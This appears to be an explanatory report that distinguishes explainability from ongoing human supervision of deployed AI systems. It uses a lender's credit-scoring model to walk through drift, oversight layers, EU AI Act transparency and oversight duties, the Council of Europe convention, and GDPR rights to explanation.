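# Continuous supervision of deployed AI systems and its relation to explainability

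## What it means to explain an AI system and to supervise it in use

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Lawmakers and professional bodies commonly demand that these systems be explainable and continuously supervised. A system is explainable if someone can give understandable reasons why it produced an output. Continuous supervision means gathering evidence about the system throughout its use and having the power to correct or stop it. Rules on transparent AI often contain both demands, but meeting them takes different information and often different people.

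### Three questions about one lender

A lender might receive 10,000 loan applications a month and use a model to score how likely each applicant is to repay, based on their file. It refuses everyone whose score falls below a cut-off. Suppose 5% of the model's outputs are wrong at launch, or 500 a month. Some of these errors are approvals of people who then default, and the rest are refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender has to wait for the correct answer, called the label, for applicants who got a loan. It usually never learns the label for those it refused, because they have no repayment record for the loan, so even the 5% is an estimate.

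In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) take two terms for the organisations involved from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and find them useful outside the law too. The provider develops the system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Here the provider is a software company and the deployer is the lender. The applicants are the affected persons. A reviewer is a credit officer whom the lender assigns to check the model's outputs and authorises to intervene.

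An applicant refused credit wants to know which facts in the file pulled the score below the cut-off, and perhaps what would have to change. The lender's head of credit risk worries about whether the model still gets about 5% of cases wrong, as it did in testing, or now gets 8% wrong. Both have reason to ask who, if anyone, can reverse a wrong refusal, move the cut-off or switch the model off.

Explaining a decision to an applicant requires that applicant's file and the model. Measuring the error rate requires many outputs and labels collected over time, and it doesn't explain any individual decision. Intervening requires authority, access and another way to handle applications once the model is off. If the error rate climbs to 8%, the lender makes 300 more mistakes a month, but it could still accurately explain to every applicant how the model arrived at the score. The explanation describes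 a computation, which can run exactly as designed and still give the wrong answer.

### Why a test before release leaves two of the questions open

A test before release measures a model only on the test's cases and under its conditions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with practitioners and officials. They call such tests valuable but limited, since most take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They recommend measuring systems again after release. One of their headings for that work, "Does the system continue to work as intended?", matches the head of credit risk's question almost word for word.

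First, the mix of applicants may change. Suppose the model errs on 4% of salaried applicants and 14% of self-employed ones, and the self-employed submit 10% of applications at launch. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 30%, the rate becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 14% = 7%, or 700 wrong outputs a month instead of 500, although the model hasn't changed. The test result still holds for the population tested, but a different population is now applying. This is one form of drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between that data and the right answer.

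Software changes too. The provider may retrain the model, or the lender's technicians may alter the application form so that a field for monthly income now holds annual income. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. An organisation has to check new features against its policies before turning them on.

A system may also come to be used on cases that nobody had in mind. A model that the lender tested on personal loans may be scoring car loans or small firms a year later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists, among common false assumptions, the belief that automated systems will meet only the conditions their designers foresaw. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed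 to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The system's training data contained too few scenes of that kind.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running other software, and any of these can go wrong. Suppose the lender has an agent collect payslips, write to employers and fill in the file before the model scores it. If each step goes right 99 times in 100, and errors at different steps are independent, a 50-step task goes right from start to finish only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. It is consistent, though, with the international review's finding, reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,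 that models are less reliable on projects with many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) itself reports that there are few systematic evaluations of agents' reliability, that these lack common standards, and that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

Testing a model alone can also give a misleading picture of the agent that a developer builds by adding a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it work in steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared test conditions for language models and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Results in one format did not predict the size of the gap.

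People can lose the ability to correct or stop the system just as easily over time. On launch day a tester can confirm that the stop button works and that a credit officer has permission to press it. Six months later the officer may have left, an update may have caused refusals to be mailed automatically, or the lender may have disbanded the team that assessed applications by hand.

### Explaining an output and explaining a model

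*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), treats explainability for financial firms as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary on that paper from the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, uses the word to cover both how a system works and why it gave a particular result. Researchers often call the first kind of explanation global and the second local.

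A local explanation concerns one output. The lender might tell an applicant that she was refused mainly because her debts equal half her income and she missed two payments last spring. A global explanation describes the whole model. It might state that, across all applicants, debt relative to income counts for most, payment history comes next, and length of employment matters little. A correct global explanation can still omit the reason for a particular refusal. For example, length of employment could decide the case of an applicant who started her job three weeks ago and was otherwise near the cut-off.

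Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Here, interpretability means the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments is interpretable as it stands, since a loan officer can redo the sum by hand. Nobody can do that with a neural network with millions of parameters, so the lender would need an additional method to explain the network's scores.

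NIST (2021) set out four principles for explainable systems. The first three require a system to give evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes, in a form its users understand, and require the explanation to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. The fourth, called knowledge limits, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. To meet this fourth principle, a lender needs a person or software to compare incoming applications with those the designers had in mind, because explaining refusals is not enough. NIST's description of explainable AI therefore includes part of what this report treats as supervision.

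Transparency is a broader concept than any of these. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) describe explainability research as focused closely on the model. They argue for a broader notion that includes trade secrets, the public's understanding of data and algorithms, the markets in which personal data is traded, and the risk that too much disclosure helps people game a system. They cite a report on "algorithmic transparency" in which only one of seven recommended points dealt with algorithms; the other six concerned data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. In this broad sense, a lender that publishes its error rate every month is being transparent, even though the figure does not explain any decision. Lawyers and computer scientists define the term differently, which is one reason ongoing supervision could be included in it.

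### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight is the part of supervision in which assigned people monitor a system and can intervene. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group drafted in 2019, name three approaches to it. As quoted on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, human in the loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. The law firm Pinsent Masons paraphrases human in command more fully, as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it in a given situation, or setting how much discretion people keep while it runs.

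At the lender, a human in the loop would be a credit officer who signs each of the 10,000 decisions before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, decisions would go out automatically while an officer monitors them on a screen and can reverse any of them. The human in command would be the board, which allows the model to score personal loans but not mortgages and can withdraw it from use. *Human oversight of AI systems*, In Principle's legal commentary on the AI Act, points out that only the first arrangement rules out full automation. It interprets human in command as control over aggregate results. In its example of a system that awards pay rises, the person in charge checks that the awards as a whole respect some level of parity, without reviewing each one.

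Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists have used "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if a refusal letter waits for their signature, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless they stop it. The two arrangements look nearly alike on an ordinary day, but when the officer is ill, letters go out only under the second.

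The test depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. An officer who signs every refusal is in the loop of the lender's decision but outside the process that computes the score. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. They also disagree with the expert group, which treats a human in the loop as one way of achieving oversight. In their view, an officer whose signature the process requires is a component of that process, and becomes an overseer only by also holding a corrective role, with the preparation and means to use it. One person may hold both roles, though they warn that this reduces critical distance somewhat.

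Supervision also differs in when the officer intervenes. She may stop a refusal before it reaches the applicant, or study last month's refusals and have the cut-off moved for next month. She may also set a boundary in advance, such as barring the model from refusing loans above a certain sum on its own, and revise it as results come in. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory, respectively. Only the synchronous mode can change the individual decision. It is defined by intervention before the decision takes effect, so refusals that an officer checks overnight and releases in the morning still qualify.

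### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework came out of a meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Oversight requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. It is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

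Under the Dagstuhl definition, oversight must be "deliberate", so a loan officer who happens to see the scores is not overseeing the model unless the lender has given her that task and trained her for it. The EDPS's working definition similarly calls for at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, but the EDPS concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect. The Dagstuhl definition also covers work on aggregate data over days or weeks, and work shared by several people or organisations.

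The framework separates the task from its oversight. At the lender, the task layer contains the scoring of applications, the model, the officers who work with it and the rules they follow. Overseers are outside this layer. They monitor it, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to intervene, and act on that decision. They then repeat the loop, using what they observe next. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight needs at least three layers, each with the same loop.

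In real-time oversight, the overseer can halt, modify or override individual outputs before they cause harm. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-written report about one patient. At the lender, a credit officer notices that a refused applicant's income on file is a tenth of the income on the payslip, and overrides the refusal before the letter is sent.

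Systemic oversight means examining many cases together and changing the system, the task or the organisation around it to prevent future harm. Suppose the labels for the changed population of applicants have come in. An analyst finds 700 errors in the month, up from 500, and 420 of them concern self-employed applicants, up from 140 at launch. An officer reviewing one file at a time would not see these totals. The analyst can ask the provider to retrain the model, or send all applications from self-employed people to officers in the meantime.

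Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer at the lender might review complaints, find that several hundred refusal letters omitted the legally required reasons, and forbid automatic refusals until the letters comply. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in this layer as real-time too, but their example, a hospital compliance officer who orders the retraining of a model in response to patient reports, suggests that it is slower.

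People in each layer also pass information to those in the others. A credit officer who has overridden a dozen refusals of self-employed applicants in a week cannot retrain the model, but she can report the pattern to the analyst who can have it retrained. The layers are roles, and in a small firm one person may fill more than one. Each role depends on cues that something is wrong, which, according to Gaube and colleagues, can come from system logs, uncertainty estimates, alerts about unusual behaviour, access to inputs and outputs in context, and explanations.

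## How transparency rules came to require ongoing oversight

People who supervise a model need others to give them information, such as test results, logs and the conditions under which the model becomes unreliable. European lawmakers have mostly placed the duty to provide this information under transparency. This is the main way supervision entered transparency rules, although the same lawmakers usually put the duty to supervise in a separate principle or article.

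### The 2019 definition

The expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines defined transparency as including "traceability, explainability and communication" (quoted in Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, *Reclaiming transparency*, 2022).

Traceability means someone can later reconstruct how a result came about. The lender would have to record which version of the model scored an application, what data went in and what the credit officer then did. Explainability covers the reasons for a refusal. Communication covers what people learn about the system in general, for example that a model scores their application and that about one output in twenty is wrong.

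Traceability comes closest to supervision, because the lender can only create these records while the model is running. But the lender may never read them. The three-part definition doesn't require the lender to count last month's errors, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the model. The expert group covered monitoring and intervention under a separate requirement, human agency and oversight, where it set out the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches.

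### Two principles in one article

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention places obligations on the states that join it, which they may meet through new laws, existing laws or non-binding guidance, depending on the severity and likelihood of harm. Article 8 is headed "Transparency and oversight", so it is the obvious place to look for a rule that connects the two.

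The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty describes transparency as openness and clarity in the governance of AI systems. People who work with a system, and where appropriate those it affects, should be able to understand how it operates and reaches decisions. Suitable measures include recording where the data came from, how developers trained and tested the model, and what they did to reduce risks.

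This principle includes explainability and interpretability. The text uses both terms in their usual sense but calls for explanations only as far as they are technically feasible, given the state of the art. It describes such explanations as particularly crucial in finance, among other fields, and suggests that a list of the factors the system takes into account could be enough in some cases. It also acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot readily trace the exact path to an outcome.

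Paragraph 63 of the report describes oversight as "the second principle" in the article. Oversight covers mechanisms for monitoring, evaluating and guiding what people do with AI systems across their lifecycle. The paragraph's long list of examples includes audits, certification, data protection authorities, public consultations, education, and "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities and auditing".

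That item is a weak basis for a duty of continuous supervision. The drafters write only that oversight mechanisms "could" include it, and the wording seems to concern what AI systems are becoming able to do more than whether a particular lender's model still gets 5% of cases wrong. The convention's scope is a stronger basis. Its obligations cover a system's whole lifecycle, and the drafters' examples of lifecycle activities include operation, monitoring and retirement. In paragraph 65, they encourage states to ensure effective and reliable oversight, including human oversight, throughout that lifecycle.

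States could plausibly implement Article 8 in different ways. One might have its banking regulator audit credit models every two years, and another might make each lender report its error rate every month.

### Institutional oversight and human review

Neither measure would help an applicant who wants a person to reconsider the decision to refuse her. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes institutional oversight from human oversight. He reads "oversight" in Article 8 as institutional supervision through independent audits, review boards and authorities that monitor compliance. He uses "human oversight" to mean that a person reviews, validates or overrules individual outputs, which requires someone in or on the loop. He adds that institutional oversight may include some human review but extends well beyond it.

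The convention contains no duty of human oversight, although early drafts did. In December 2021 the preparatory committee wanted at least a right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system makes or informs. The first draft, from June 2022, extended this right to all decisions that could affect people's rights or legal interests. It also included an option, where appropriate, to deal with a person instead of a machine. Negotiators had dropped the right by July 2023 and the option by December 2023. In the final reading they removed even a bracketed mention of the importance of human review. They met in private, so the preparatory papers don't record their reasons. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement, and critics who saw the concession as a way to win signatures from non-European states.

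Article 15 of the convention requires procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The explanatory report still says these should include human review, before or after the decision, by people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Amoroso concludes that this comment can help to clarify an ambiguous text but cannot create a duty. Government experts helped write the report and no state seems to have objected to it, so under the law of treaties it could be part of the context for interpreting the convention. But the report opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation, and the drafters chose the word "should". The disclaimer also weakens any argument built on the paragraphs about continuous monitoring.

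He then derives a duty of human oversight from another source, states' obligation to actively protect human rights. He argues that AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so a person can often catch an error that the system cannot. The strength of this argument depends on how well reviewers catch such errors in practice.

### What Article 13 makes the provider hand over

The EU's AI Act binds providers and deployers directly and sets out their duties in far more detail. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so they would normally cover the lender's scoring model.

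Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency must allow providers and deployers to meet their other obligations, which for deployers include monitoring the system. On this wording, a system is not transparent enough if its deployer lacks the information needed to monitor it.

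The provider must also supply instructions for use. The third column of this table shows what the lender might find in them.

| Point in Article 13(3) | What the instructions must contain | Example for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | Whom to call when scores look wrong |
| (b)(i) to (iii) | Intended purpose, tested and expected accuracy, and known circumstances that may reduce accuracy or create risks | For personal loans only; 5% of outputs wrong in testing; less reliable for short credit histories |
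| (b)(iv) and (vii) | Where applicable, the system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output, and help with interpreting it | Each score comes with the three factors that lowered it most |
| (b)(v) and (vi) | When appropriate, performance for particular groups, and specifications for the input data | 4% errors for salaried applicants and 14% for self-employed ones; income must be monthly |
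| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements | Retraining every January |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting outputs | How an officer can hold back a refusal |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, and maintenance with its frequency, including software updates | Check the cut-off every six months |
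| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | Where to find the record of each score |

Points (b)(iv) and (vii) and part of (d) concern explanation. They make up a small share of the list, and the first two apply only "where applicable". Points (c) to (f) mostly concern the system after its release, and the lender can compare later results with the accuracy figure in (b)(ii).

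The transparency duty in these points covers information useful for supervision, but it only requires the provider to give a description. The provider can comply by stating how often the model needs maintenance and how the logs work, and someone else then has to carry out the maintenance and read the logs.

### From the instructions to the people who use them

Under Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

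Article 14(4) lists what the assigned people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. The credit officer might see on a screen that the share of refusals has jumped from 30% to 45% in a week.
- Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
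- Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods.
- Under point (d), they must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or similar procedure.

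Explainability research is most relevant to point (c), and a global explanation may help with the limitations in point (a). The research contributes little to point (e), where the officer needs access rights and a working control. Point (a) also makes human oversight broader in the Act than in Amoroso's usage, because an officer who watches for unexpected performance has to look at many outputs over time, as well as the one she is reviewing.

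Deployers must carry out the oversight that providers are required to make possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

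The lender must also monitor the system based on the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider, which has monitoring duties of its own. If the lender has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, notify the provider or distributor and the responsible authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and inform applicants that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system.

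Because the lender uses the provider's instructions to monitor the system, an omission in them can leave a gap in supervision. Suppose the provider considers separate figures for self-employed applicants inappropriate and reports only the overall error rate of 5%. After the advertising campaign, the lender finds a rate of 7%. Its head of credit risk can calculate that 14% of self-employed cases now go wrong, but she doesn't know whether that rate was the same at launch. If it was, the mix of applicants has changed. Otherwise, the model may need repair.

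If EU financial services law already sets requirements for a deployer's internal governance, as it does for banks, the deployer fulfils the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. Financial regulation therefore determines how closely such a bank must watch its model's error rate, while a lender outside those rules would owe the monitoring duty under the AI Act itself.

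A lender cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an officer sign every decision, at least under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a consultation draft that may change. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification because it doesn't change the purpose or area for which the system is intended. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk.

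### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and entered into force on 27 July 2026. In its recitals, legislators cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment.

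The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page gives the same dates for the deployer's duties. The amendments, reproduced on the Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, change Articles 25 and 27 but not the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26.

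The dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. It also notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have largely applied since 2 August 2026. These require telling people that they are interacting with an AI system and marking or disclosing synthetic content. They involve no ongoing oversight, so "transparency" covers quite different obligations even within one law.

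A transitional rule may matter more to the lender than the start date. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could put its model into service in November 2027 and run it for years outside these rules, provided that nobody significantly redesigns it. Drift is not a design change, so if the applicants change and the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the model stays exempt from the monitoring duty that would reveal the rise. Other laws may still require the lender to act.

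### Visibility or explanation

Article 13 has extended transparency to maintenance and logs, but Busuioc and colleagues argue that the concept has narrowed in another respect. They write that transparency originally meant outsiders could examine documents, data or code for themselves, which they call the logic of disclosure. Under what they call the logic of communication, the organisation under scrutiny decides what to describe and how. Their example is the European Central Bank, which resisted giving access to raw information and, in its 2003 annual report, described transparency as including the work of structuring information so that the public can understand it.

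Some methods explain an opaque model by fitting a second, simpler model to its behaviour, often using different input features. Critics object that the provider controls the method, has an interest in how the explanation makes the model look, and can keep the original model secret. An applicant assessed by the model therefore can't independently check whether the explanation is true.

Busuioc and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show what is at stake. A tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and officials told families who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. A plausible explanation of each decision would not have revealed the pattern across families, and the families had no way to look for it themselves.

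The article analyses the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which already required that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. Busuioc and colleagues find that this requirement allowed several readings, and they fear that providers would settle for poor or incomplete measures. A provider might only explain how to read a score and list known biases, or it might explain how the system arrives at its scores, or it might disclose the system's workings and decision logic. It could supply all the required instructions, including accuracy statistics, without disclosing the model's internal workings to anyone.

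One objection is that disclosure would achieve little, because hardly any applicant could make sense of a network with millions of parameters. Some scholars also warn that publishing source code lets people game a system. Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, researchers and regulators can examine a disclosed model and raise the alarm on other people's behalf. They add that gaming is mainly a problem for poorly designed systems, since someone who "games" a credit rating by getting out of debt has become more creditworthy, which is the aim. The gaming argument is convincing for debt but less so for fraud detection, where people may learn to hide a signal without changing the conduct behind it.

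The adopted Act differs somewhat from the 2021 proposal. It requires instructions to describe the mechanisms for handling logs, which Busuioc and colleagues do not list among the proposal's required contents, and it gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither change gives outsiders access to the model, and the provider still writes the instructions.

Supervision still meets part of the objection. A lender that counts errors itself has evidence that the provider did not prepare. If the instructions give an error rate of 5% and the lender finds 7%, it can challenge the provider without seeing the code. This check is incomplete, since the lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It also does little for applicants or journalists who want to examine the model, because Article 26 doesn't require the lender to publish what it finds.

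### Why explanation and oversight work better as separate duties

Some of this disagreement arises because lawyers and computer scientists expect different things from transparency. Larsson and Heintz noted that explainability research focuses closely on the model. The convention's drafters, by contrast, start from how to govern everything people do with the model. Busuioc and colleagues point out that engineers developed explanation methods to investigate and troubleshoot their own models, and that others later offered these methods as a solution to public accountability problems.

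Lawyers and computer scientists may differ on what it takes to "interpret a system's output" under Article 13. A lawyer may be satisfied if the instructions state that a score of 600 corresponds to an 8% chance of default and that scores are unreliable for applicants with less than a year of records. Writing those instructions requires no explainability method. A computer scientist may instead rank the factors behind each score without giving an error rate.

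The best reason to keep transparency and oversight as separate duties is that the explanatory report lists exceptions only for transparency. It makes explanation subject to technical feasibility, treats transparency as a question of degree, and requires states to balance disclosure against trade secrets, privacy and national security. Although the report accepts technical limits as a reason to expect less explanation, it cites the complexity of AI systems as a reason to encourage effective oversight.

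If oversight were only a part of transparency, the provider of an unexplainable network might claim that these exceptions also excuse it from supporting oversight. Where the duties are separate, a lender that cannot fully explain why it refused a loan must still monitor the model that produced the refusal.

Separate duties also make failures easier to identify. A regulator could find a provider's instructions complete under Article 13 but still object under Article 26 that the lender's credit officer lacks the power to override a score. Under a single duty to be transparent, the lender might cite its well-written refusal letters as evidence of compliance even if nobody was monitoring the error rate.

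Separating the duties has a drawback, however, because they rely on much of the same information. The convention's drafters call accountability inseparable from transparency and oversight, since people can assign responsibility more easily when they understand how a system works. If one department at the lender answers applicants while another tracks errors, the second may never hear about complaints that could explain why errors are rising. Article 13(3)(d) partly connects the two tasks by requiring providers to describe oversight measures together with the technical aids for interpreting outputs.

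Outside EU law, institutions have set the boundary between explainability and supervision differently. NIST's voluntary principles include a limited form of supervision within explainability, through the principle of knowledge limits. The Council of Europe's convention, which the United States, Canada and Japan helped to negotiate, lists oversight alongside transparency and lets each state choose how to provide them.

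The lender would have different duties under each rule. If it followed NIST's principles, it would screen for unfamiliar applications but would not have to appoint an officer with the power to stop the model. Under the convention, its duties would depend on the law of its own country. The AI Act would require it to assign overseers, keep logs for at least six months and suspend use when a risk appears, but these duties do not apply to credit models before December 2027.

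## Explanations of individual decisions

A lender in the EU that uses an automated system to refuse a loan application must explain the decision if the applicant asks. This duty comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disputed how much this covers, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

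### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, named in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how it had assessed her. The company had given her little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

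CK then sued the city. The Vienna court's expert thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. There was reason to check because the information the company had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

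In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. A formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, and the complexity of the computation does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The company must also explain why its real assessment of CK, the applicant in the case, differed from the one it had shown her.

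The judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. They left that decision to the Vienna court, so the judgment doesn't guarantee that such an explanation is always enough. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

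A controller that invokes a trade secret or other people's protected data must now give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. An Austrian provision that excluded access to trade secrets as a rule is incompatible with this requirement. This procedure partly answers Busuioc and colleagues' complaint that a provider can control its own explanation. An outsider can now compare the explanation with the model, although the applicant may still never see the model herself.

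The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case note, reports that in the earlier SCHUFA case the Court counted a credit score as such a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an officer simply sign off on the result the score indicates. But if the officer weighs the score against other evidence and reaches her own judgment, the refusal may fall outside the right.

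### What Article 86 adds

The AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation that covers more of these mixed decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision it took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with an exception for one category of system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

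Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not use the word "solely", so it can also cover decisions in which a person takes part. Suppose the model scores an applicant just above the cut-off, but a credit officer refuses her because her payslips don't match her bank statements. An account of the model's logic would leave out the reason for the refusal. Under Article 86, the lender would have to describe both the score's role in the decision and the officer's finding.

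Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, the GDPR covers a fully automatic refusal, while Article 86 covers an officer's refusal informed by the score. BEUC also wants guidelines asking deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons when they decline to explain. It argues that an explanation should contain enough information for a consumer to recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain to the authorities. These are an interest group's proposals, and they go beyond what Article 86 requires.

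It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which applies to those systems only from 2 December 2027.

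The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably covers no systems until December 2027, because the text requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III, though one could argue that being listed is enough. The transitional rule for older systems could delay the right further. In the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, that rule exempts operators from the whole Regulation, which would include Article 86.

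### Dividing a score among the inputs

Neither law prescribes a method for producing explanations. One common approach is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output.

Take an applicant whose debts equal 50% of her income, who has missed two payments and who has been in her job for one year. Real models are usually too large to write out, but suppose this one computes:

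score = 680 − 1.5 × (debt − 30) − 30 × missed − 5 × (5 − years) − 0.25 × (debt − 30) × missed

Here "debt" means debts as a percentage of income. The last term makes debt count for more when someone has also missed payments. Her score is 680 − 30 − 60 − 20 − 10 = 560, below the cut-off of 600.

An attribution requires comparing her with another applicant. A typical approved applicant might have debts of 30%, no missed payments and five years in the job, which gives a score of 680. The formula makes it obvious how to divide most of the 120-point difference, but 10 of those points arise only because she has both high debts and missed payments, and it is unclear which of the two they should be attributed to.

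The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the general form of this problem in 1953, for players who have to split what they win together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted his solution to machine learning in a method called SHAP. The Shapley value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

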